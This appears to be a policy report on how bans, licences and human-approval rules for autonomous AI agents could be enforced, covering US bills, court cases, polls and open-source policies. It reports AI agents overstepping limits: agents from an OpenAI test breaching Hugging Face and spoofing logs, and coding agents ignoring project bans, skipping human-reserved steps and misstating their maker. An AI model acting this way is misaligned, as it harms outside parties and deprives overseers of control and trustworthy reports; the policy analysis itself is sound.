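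A licence has an advantage over a ban because the company has to go to the regulator and cannot sell a model to the public in secret. A U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would work roughly like this. As introduced, the bill would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system commercially without meeting its requirements for developers, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters) on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

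A laboratory can use a model internally for months before releasing it. A rule that applies at release might miss that period, unless auditors work inside the company, as Khanna proposes.

Laboratories also leave plenty of evidence. They keep logs, their employees write emails and sometimes report their employers, and victims complain. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. Logs are less reliable if agents can write to them, and some of the transcripts from that attack were spoofed.

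A rule requiring human approval is hard to enforce even in a laboratory. The log may record that someone clicked "approve", but not whether that person understood the request. An inspector could check by planting test requests, if the law allowed it.

### Companies that rent a model

The lamp shop from the earlier examples is one of perhaps hundreds of thousands of businesses that run agents on a rented model. Regulators can enforce a ban or a licensing rule on all of them through the supplier, without visiting any of them. If the shop lost its model, it could move to another supplier or pay someone to host an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download.

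The supplier is much less useful for enforcing an approval rule, because it can see the model's request to pay a refund but not the approval, which happens in the shop's own software. An inspector would have to visit, and inspections alone would give the shop little reason to comply. Suppose employees' reviews cost the shop $3,000 a year, an inspector visits one business in 200 each year, and the fine is $10,000. By skipping the reviews, the shop would save $3,000 a year and face an average of $50 a year in fines. The fine would have to be $600,000 for the average to match the savings, and a fine that large would probably close the shop.

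Officials can enforce the rules better if someone outside the company controls the check or has a reason to complain. A payment company could refuse any transfer above a set sum without an employee's password, whatever agent the shop uses. Under California's SB 947, a worker who believes that software dismissed him has a strong reason to complain to the Labor Commissioner, but a customer who receives too large a refund has no strong reason to report it.

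### People who run a model at home

An individual can download an open-weight model, write a short scaffold and leave the agent running on a computer at home. Nobody has a list of people who do this. An inspector would see nothing without searching the house, and the agent may leave no outside evidence until it contacts somebody else's computer. An approval rule is easy to evade because the person who would have to add the approval step can leave it out.

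A ban or a licence can be enforced in practice only when a model is published. Biometric Update reports that S. 2938's restriction on deployment would include open-source release, so a developer would have to comply before publishing its model. Enforcement at publication would not affect models that people have already downloaded. To stop a few people from running careless agents, it would also burden researchers and small firms that use open-weight models harmlessly.

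Home users matter more for some dangers than for others. The planners Cohen and colleagues describe would need far more training than an individual can afford, so a home user could run one only if a laboratory published it or somebody stole it. An agent can send fraudulent emails without such planning ability.

| Who runs the agent | Ban | Licence | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Practical for a limit on training; hard for a limit on behaviour | Practical at release; needs resident auditors for internal use | Logs show the click but not the attention |
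| Company with a rented model | Practical through the supplier | Practical for the model; too many agents to license each one | Practical if a bank or payment company holds the check; otherwise depends on complaints |
| Individual with an open-weight model | Only before somebody publishes the model | Only before somebody publishes the model | Almost impossible |

### A small-scale test in open-source software

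Some open-source communities already ban unsupervised agents. Open-source projects publish their code and let strangers submit changes, which maintainers accept or reject. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined the 2,000 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. They found 281 policies on AI contributions. About 83% permit or encourage AI in code, usually with conditions, and 15% forbid it. Twenty-six of the policies disallow fully autonomous agents to guard against poor contributions.

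The wording of these bans varies. Bitcoin's maintainers write that pull requests "should not be opened or driven by autonomous agents". The maintainers of Requests, a widely used Python library, allow "Absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw", a popular agent that people can leave running by itself. Somebody who glances at an agent's work before submitting it might satisfy the Requests rule but break Bitcoin's. The Requests maintainers also threaten to ban any account that behaves like a bot, even if it belongs to a person, so they don't have to prove that it doesn't.

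Maintainers mostly object to the burden of review. Agents produce plausible changes with little effort, but a volunteer has to read each one to discover that it is worthless. Maintainers call these contributions "AI slop". They also expect whoever submits a change to understand it and answer questions about it, and two-thirds of the policies require a high level of human involvement.

Hora and colleagues leave for future research whether contributors follow the policies. The closest evidence is an experiment in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), which asked four coding agents to fix 106 real issues from 49 projects with rules on AI contributions. Each agent received a copy of the project, including its rules, and prepared a change ready to submit. About 30 of the issues came from projects that ban AI contributions altogether,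 where an agent could comply only by declining the work because of the ban.

No agent did so in any of the 118 valid runs. Across all the types of rule, agents opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs. This is a problem for projects such as llama.cpp, a program for running models at home, whose maintainers tell agents to "STOP" in a file.

The agents' ignorance of the ban was only part of the problem. When Yang and colleagues put the exact words of the ban into a file that the agents load automatically, three of the four still never refused, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs. They then told agents that had broken the ban which clause they had violated and asked them to fix it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, withdrawing its work in 7 of 30 cases, while GPT-5.5 never withdrew its work.

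Agents responded better to rules that only added a step. After one correction, both of those models disclosed their use of AI in 18 of 19 cases. GPT-5.3-Codex often named the wrong company as its maker, so labels that agents write about themselves may be false.

Some projects also reserve a step for a person, but in 37 unaided runs, no agent left that step to a human. Although the sample is small, it supports building an approval step into the scaffold instead of trusting the model to stop.

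The experiment is a limited test of bans on unsupervised agents because it used total bans on AI contributions. Its 30 runs without a refusal are also compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 12%. In addition, it measured what agents do when asked to fix something, but in practice the person who starts the agent can read the rules and choose another project. Nobody seems to have counted how many unsupervised agents still submit work to projects that ban them. Counting them would be difficult because violations "leave barely any trace", as Yang and colleagues put it.

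Maintainers have an advantage over governments because nothing enters their projects without their agreement. They can reject bad work without finding out who or what wrote it, and in 91 of the policies they threaten to close such pull requests with little or no review. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label submissions that appear automated and close them after three days unless a person responds. PocketBase's maintainers stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders for a time, which kept out helpful contributors as well as agents.

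The bans may also prove temporary. The maintainers of NetBox, a network management tool, removed their ban on AI-generated pull requests and wrote guidance for agents instead.

### Platforms that try to keep agents out

Large platforms also control access, but they have to let customers in, and an agent can look like one. The leading American test is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken a federal computer-hacking law.

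The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, it was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms. The hacking law requires Amazon to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains that the court decided the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's servers, because Comet needs a user's direction to shop there. The judges also thought that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

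The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and blocked Meta's Muse from its store (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The latest ruling narrowed the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). Neither side has won the case, and the August ruling decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the hacking claim as it then stood.

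Platforms can also use contracts that forbid automated access and the law of trespass, according to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026). eBay used trespass law in 2000 against a firm whose program generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Platforms also use technical tests to tell people from software. These worked well against simple programs, which visit pages at inhuman speed and identify themselves, but less well against an agent that controls a browser in which the user has already logged in. Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised the agent in its Comet browser as an ordinary Chrome browser.

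Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race that wastes effort on both sides, and they think the law should mostly let the agents in. They defend three principles:

- Delegation: people who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent they have authorised.
- Transparency: agents should identify their purpose and whom they act for, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents.
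- Proportional restriction: platforms should limit agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means.

The argument for delegation is that an agent needs no rights of its own because it only exercises its user's rights. This is convincing when an agent buys one lamp at its user's request. It is weaker when using an agent changes what the user can do, for example when 10,000 customers' agents check the price of the same lamp every second, or when one agent can return more goods in a day than a person could in a year. The third principle would let a platform limit the number of requests or returns, but not exclude agents altogether.

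The dispute suggests that legislators may not be able to rely on platforms to enforce limits on autonomy. Platforms have their own reasons to exclude agents. Perplexity accuses Amazon of wanting to exclude them so that shoppers see its advertising, which agents ignore. If the law required platforms to turn away unsupervised agents, Amazon could reject a competitor's agent and claim to be obeying the law. Amazon would also struggle to tell which agents were unsupervised, because it cannot see whether the customer approved the purchase.

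### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Lieu–Moran bill, H.R. 9917, regulates the companies that run the largest models, which avoids the problem of finding agents. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January.

The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply only to systems that meet the $100 million training test and the $500 million revenue test described earlier, and that the operator offers to others. The training test uses current cloud prices. Enforcement would work as follows:

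1. The Department of Homeland Security would write rules within 90 days. They would require each covered company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.
2. A company that learned of a covered incident would have to report it within 15 days. Covered incidents include a system that interferes with a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.
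3. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown.
4. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and warn users. The department would then check that it had complied.
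5. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. They would come after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so they punish delay without physically preventing it.

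The bill does fairly well on the four questions. It applies to a few rich companies that would find it expensive to leave the American market, and outsiders would quickly notice if a popular model kept running after a shutdown order. The bill is weaker on advance inspection because it provides for an audit after an order but does not itself require a practice shutdown. The department might therefore not discover until an emergency that a switch doesn't work, though it could require drills in its rules.

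The bill probably would not have covered the July attack, although its sponsors cited the attack when they introduced it. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. It excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside an OpenAI test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the agents had left that environment by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a reasonable defence.

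The revenue test leaves a wider gap because it can exempt new products as well as unreleased models. If "technology" means a particular model, one that went on sale in March 2026 would have earned no revenue in 2025 and would be exempt until January 2027, when the company might already have replaced it. The gap is smaller if the word covers a whole family of models. The department could fix this in its required annual update of the definitions. Alternatively, Congress could drop the revenue test and count any unauthorised access to outside computers as an incident, even if it began during model testing.

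In other respects the bill may cover too much. It counts a "loss-of-control scenario" as an incident, a term that includes a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include an agent that deletes messages its user wanted to keep. Companies with millions of users might send the department many trivial reports unless its rules set a minimum level of seriousness.

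The 15-day reporting deadline is also slow. The agents in the July attack used their message board for about a week, so a report on the last permitted day would have come after the attack was over. Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires the Secretary to first find that an incident has occurred. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, writes in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that it is "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also worries that companies would do the minimum it requires instead of competing on safety.

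Thierer is probably right about speed, but the company can act before the government does, so requiring it to keep a working switch may be more useful than letting the government order its use. This requirement helps only with models that run on the company's own computers, because nobody can switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The bill also exempts anyone who operates or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

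### Chips and computing power

Training is easier to police than use because it needs so much hardware. A chip performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would take about 317 years to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar pause, while 4,000 such chips would take about a month. A regulator could require chip makers to report large sales and cloud companies to report customers who rent thousands of chips at once. A developer could split its training among several cloud companies, but each would still see a very large customer unless the developer used many companies, which would slow the training.

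The Kill Switch Act sets its limit in dollars, which makes it less stable because the amount of computing it allows changes with prices. If renting that chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, about 18 times the Sanders–Casar threshold. If the price fell to $1, the same money would buy twice as much training. As computing became cheaper, models just as dangerous as before would become exempt.

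Controls on computing power do little to limit what an agent does after training. An agent that handles refunds and one that commits fraud can use the same model and about the same amount of computing. Running a small open-weight model may take only a good home computer, so a limit strict enough to prevent it would also restrict ordinary gaming computers. These controls are suited to enforcing a ban on training very capable planners, as Cohen and colleagues propose, but are almost useless for enforcing an approval rule.

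### Activity abroad

A national ban could push training to another country, although moving thousands of chips is slow and conspicuous. Governments can restrict chip exports. They can also restrict access to finished models, as with the June restrictions on two Anthropic models. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors cited those restrictions in their statement, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. Export controls therefore already give the American government a way to limit who can use a model that an American company hosts.

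The United States has much less control over foreign companies. The Kill Switch Act would allow investigations abroad "consistent with applicable law", but American officials generally need another government's permission to inspect a data centre in its territory. They could fine a foreign company that sells to Americans and has assets in the United States, but they could do little about a foreign developer that publishes its model for free. An American who disliked a domestic ban could turn to a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company and one of the four models that Yang and colleagues tested.

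Khanna wants a treaty with China. The two governments could verify a limit on training by counting chips if they let inspectors in, but neither could verify that millions of the other's citizens were approving their agents' purchases.

### Liability instead of inspection

Legislators could leave companies free to run agents and make them pay for any harm the agents cause. Officials would not have to define autonomy or inspect anything in advance. The company, which knows its agent best, would choose the precautions.

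Liability gives companies enough reason to take precautions only if victims can prove their claims. Suppose a company could spend $100,000 a year on an approval step that cuts the annual chance of a $5 million loss to its customers from 4% to 1%. The step is worthwhile because it prevents an average of $150,000 in harm a year. But if customers can prove only half their claims, the step saves the company an average of $75,000 a year in damages, so the company will skip it. Courts could restore the incentive by doubling damages, or the law could presume that a company is at fault if it has not kept proper records.

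The law also has to make clear who pays for the harm an agent causes. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court treated the user as the one who accessed Amazon. That reasoning concerns one hacking law, but if courts applied it to accidents, a shopper might have to pay for an agent's mistakes even though its developer was much better placed to prevent them. Warner's bill would put duties on the agent's provider, which seems fairer to the shopper but leaves out agents without a provider, such as those people assemble at home.

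An individual with $20,000 in savings who causes $5 million in damage can pay for only a tiny part of it. Even the largest company could not compensate the victims of the catastrophes that worry Cohen and colleagues. Khanna's plan to require liability insurance would help with losses that an insurer could cover. But insurers would probably want to examine a model before risking their own money on it, so private inspectors would do some of the work that liability was meant to make unnecessary.

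## Support among researchers, the public and legislators

Support for limits on AI is broad but hard to interpret, because campaigners and press reports often treat support for one rule as support for another. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should stay under human control may want a ban on certain systems, licences for their developers, or human approval before an agent spends money. Many people probably have no particular rule in mind.

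### What AI researchers think

Some AI researchers have published arguments for a prohibition, but their papers don't show how many others agree. The closest thing to a measurement is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

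The interviewers defined a "red line" as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Participants disagreed about whether such lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often before being asked about it. A red line in this sense is similar to a prohibition but not identical, since the response could be an emergency inspection.

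Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 25 agreed. They found some through papers on self-improving AI and others through personal connections, so the sample is too small and unusual to show what share of the field holds each view. They also used Claude to sort the answers for their charts. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People who think a danger is remote have less reason to want a law against it.

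A larger survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), asked AI researchers about a government ban, but on AI that has experiences of its own rather than on autonomous agents. About 250 researchers answered each question. On a scale that appears to run from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), their answers on a ban averaged −0.91. They were close to neutral on passing regulation now (−0.09) and supported immediate safeguards by developers (0.79). The same people can therefore oppose a ban and want precautions, so a researcher's worry about AI is a poor guide to which rule they support.

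Neither study asked about banning fully autonomous agents, and it is unclear how many AI researchers would support such a ban.

Researchers also disagree about human oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that governments and companies should honour the 2024 Beijing statement's line on self-improvement. It would require human oversight of automated AI research until there is a strong safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. Using AI to review AI would not be enough. The paper also names research programmes that aim for self-improvement without human oversight, including one at the startup Recursive that relies on automated review. Recursive acknowledges that safety is an unsolved research problem.

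### The letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow down AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within a day. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures.

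Many people with first-hand knowledge signed the letter, but their request was modest. They asked for the ability to slow down, but not for a slowdown to begin, a ban on agents, or a licensing or approval requirement. The tools might help officials enforce a limit on training, but would do little to ensure that someone reads an agent's payment requests. The signatures also don't show what share of employees agreed, since those who didn't sign may have objected, been indifferent or never seen the letter.

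An open letter from October 2025 went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence. ControlAI, a British campaign group, supports that goal and considers slowing down inadequate. Its founder, Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slower progress towards superintelligence does nothing about the danger once it is built. Counting the two letters' signatories together would combine people who want a ban with people who want the option of a delay.

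### What the polls asked

The highest figure for a ban comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal in September 2026. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

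The question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so a voter who wanted only the pause may have answered yes. It also described a future regulator that would set safety rules, which made a pause sound less drastic.

Support for a halt was much weaker when polls worded the question differently. A Politico poll found 48% in favour of pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% in favour of continuing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, about a week after the Data for Progress results came out. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most preferred to slow it down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Public opinion probably did not change much in that week. CBS asked about AI as a whole, including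 chatbots and medical research, while the Sanders–Casar question was about the most powerful systems.

None of these polls asked about banning fully autonomous agents. A person could support a ban on superintelligence and still accept an agent that books travel without supervision, or the reverse.

The evidence on support for licences is thinner. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports strong support among voters in battleground states for a new federal agency and a government-designed safety test. This may be the survey in AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), which covered 3,969 likely voters in eight states in February. The institute campaigns for public oversight of AI, so it had an interest in the result. A government test is a licence only if a company must pass it before releasing its model, and voters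 who like the idea may not have considered what should happen to a popular product that fails.

The most neutral poll question was also the least specific. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 people whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. In the results, published as *AI Topline* (2026), 65% said too little, 26% about right and 8% too much. Even among Republicans, 53% said too little. This is good evidence that Americans want more regulation, but it doesn't show what kind, because someone who wants labels on AI-generated pictures would give the same answer as someone who wants to close OpenAI.

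People agree most about keeping a human involved in serious decisions. In *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reported that 79% of 1,976 adults said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. Morning Consult conducted the poll during a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2026), 81% preferred that AI and a person together read medical scans, while 14% preferred a person alone and 3% AI alone. According to the university's commentary, most people would want a human involved even if the AI had proved more accurate.

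These questions concern killing and diagnosis, where nearly everyone would expect a check, so they don't show whether people want to approve a £310 flight booked by an agent. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports more generally that people are more open to AI assisting with some high-stakes decisions than making them alone. About 8 in 10 adults told the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, that it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. But "under human control" could mean an approval rule, a kill switch or a ban.

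People may also support approval rules in polls but turn off approval prompts when they use an agent. Most of Claude Code's users, for example, have turned off at least some permission prompts. Those users are not a sample of the public, and the prompts protected code rather than lives. Still, legislators who pass an approval rule because it polls well could find that the same voters resent the prompts.

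### The bills in Congress

The American bills on AI agents and powerful models also differ in what they would do. The table gives their status in early December 2026, and its last column is a rough judgement.

| Bill | Main rule | Sponsors | Stage | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban and temporary pause | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Introduced; Senate Commerce and House Oversight committees | Poor under this president |
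| Human Control Over AI Act | Ban on self-improving models, then licences | Khanna (Democrat) | Planned | Poor under this president |
| AI AGENT Act | Registration of agents' providers | Warner (Democrat) | Introduced; Senate Commerce committee | Uncertain without a Republican sponsor |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Power to shut down large models | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Introduced; House Homeland Security committee | Better, but little time this session |
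| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Introduced; House Energy and Commerce committee; Trahan is rewriting it | Good only if both parties stay with it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal standards for tracking and controlling agents | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Introduced | Fair, since it mainly asks for standards |
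| AI Emergency Button Act | Compulsory shutdown mechanism | Kennedy (Republican) | Blocked in the Senate in September | Poor this session |

Only Democrats and an independent who caucuses with them have sponsored the bans, while every bill with sponsors from both parties would still let developers build agents. None of the seven bills has human approval as its main rule, though the Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest. According to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), its standards would cover ways for people to grant and revoke an agent's access and monitor it in real time. They wouldn't require a person to approve each action.

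Some members of Congress from both parties instead want to make operators pay for harm their AI agents cause. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a FRONTIER Act hearing in November and a package that could reach a vote in December. The Kill Switch Act was also still in committee in late November. The main debate over most of these bills will therefore begin in January.

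### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

In the November 2026 elections, the Democrats won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing. Lieu, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, has also won the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, which gives him influence over the agenda.

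The Democratic majorities are still too small to pass a law without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. A bill to ban superintelligence currently has no Republican sponsor.

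Giella suggests that Trump may have to reconsider his position on AI because it is one of the few subjects on which the parties agree. In one sign of agreement, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran co-chairs, to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. But Trump has opposed slowing AI development, so he is more likely to sign a bill that requires incident reports than one that stops companies from training models.

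The elections also provide only a weak mandate for any rule about agents. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their choice, but that category covers both fear of rogue agents and anger about electricity bills. In the same elections, voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, says that 81% of voters in its own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety, but few people would say they wanted a candidate who opposed it.

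Democrats have not yet agreed on who should write the rules. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own powers. Without a panel, a broad bill could need approval from many committees. Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft, the Great American AI Act, into 11 bills because it would have gone to as many as eight committees.

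### What Executive Order 14409 rules out

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several departments to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. Press accounts often describe the order as ruling out mandatory licensing, but this provision states only that Section 3 does not authorise it.

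An agency could not use this section of the order to turn the voluntary scheme into a licence. Congress could still create a licence by law, and a later president could revoke the order. The order covers models rather than actions, so it does not address whether a person must approve an agent's payments.

The wording reflects a dispute inside the administration. Before the May draft, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs for sale in the United States. Both the May draft and the final order forbid that approach, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some people involved had pushed for mandatory testing, while a deputy director of the National Economic Council pushed for the language against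 licences. The order mainly affects the bills by signalling that Trump would probably veto anything like Khanna's plan.

### Federal law as a floor or a ceiling

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, is the most developed attempt at a bipartisan law for powerful models. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about the models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. The Commerce Secretary could also order an emergency suspension of a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power extends to internal use, it could have applied to OpenAI's unreleased model in July, which the Kill Switch Act probably would not have covered.

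The main argument is about state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If the federal rule gave companies 15 days to report an incident and California required a report within three, treating federal law as a ceiling would override California's rule. Treating it as a floor would let California keep its rule, and only states with weaker rules would have to change.

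On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would make the bill's federal standards a floor instead of a ceiling. Politico reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Making the standards a floor should help win support from Democrats such as Lieu, who has said he would reject a bill that treats them as a ceiling. But losing Obernolte, the Republican co-author, would make it harder to override a veto.

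Supporters of a single national standard reasonably object to the number of state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. An agent sold nationally might face dozens of different duties. Opponents of a single standard think state law is likely to be the only law for some time. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the temporary freeze in the draft Great American AI Act, warning that technology companies would use it in court to get state protections struck down.

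The dispute does not follow party lines neatly. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate. Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary that June (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

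The FRONTIER Act would affect some state rules on agents more than others. California's SB 947 would probably survive either version because it regulates employers who use automated systems to dismiss people, not the developers. A state law requiring AI companies to let outside auditors examine their agents would be much more vulnerable to a federal ceiling on state regulation. States may act before Congress does. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments in November.

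### Britain, the EU and China

A British bill to ban superintelligence has more visible support than its American equivalent but is unlikely to become law. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, in September 2026. Its definition of superintelligence, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources developers could use to build such systems.

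That definition excludes agents like the lamp shop's, which act unsupervised but could not overpower the authorities. It might include a model that is extremely good at hacking government computers, even if a person approves every step. The effect would depend largely on how officials used the power over precursors, which could reach ordinary data centres.

*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach. That is notable support for a new idea, but a small share of Parliament, since the House of Commons alone has 650 members. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November as the date of the bill's second reading, its first full debate, and describes the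 bill as unlikely to get much further. Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's help. The government has also rejected a kill switch, while Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a broader AI bill.

The EU has focused on oversight rather than prohibition. It has postponed the AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems, which suggests that even this milder approach has been hard to put into practice.

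China's leaders have endorsed human control of AI in general terms. *AI Bill* (Stanisland Magazine, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping spoke at a conference in Shanghai of AI always remaining under human control. When Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, a Foreign Ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering" and "vicious competition". Neither remark commits China to a ban, a licence or an approval rule. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees, a professor from China, said that people there mostly doubt that AI could rapidly improve itself and that Chinese companies care more about applications. If that is right, Chinese officials may see little need for a treaty to prevent rapid self-improvement.

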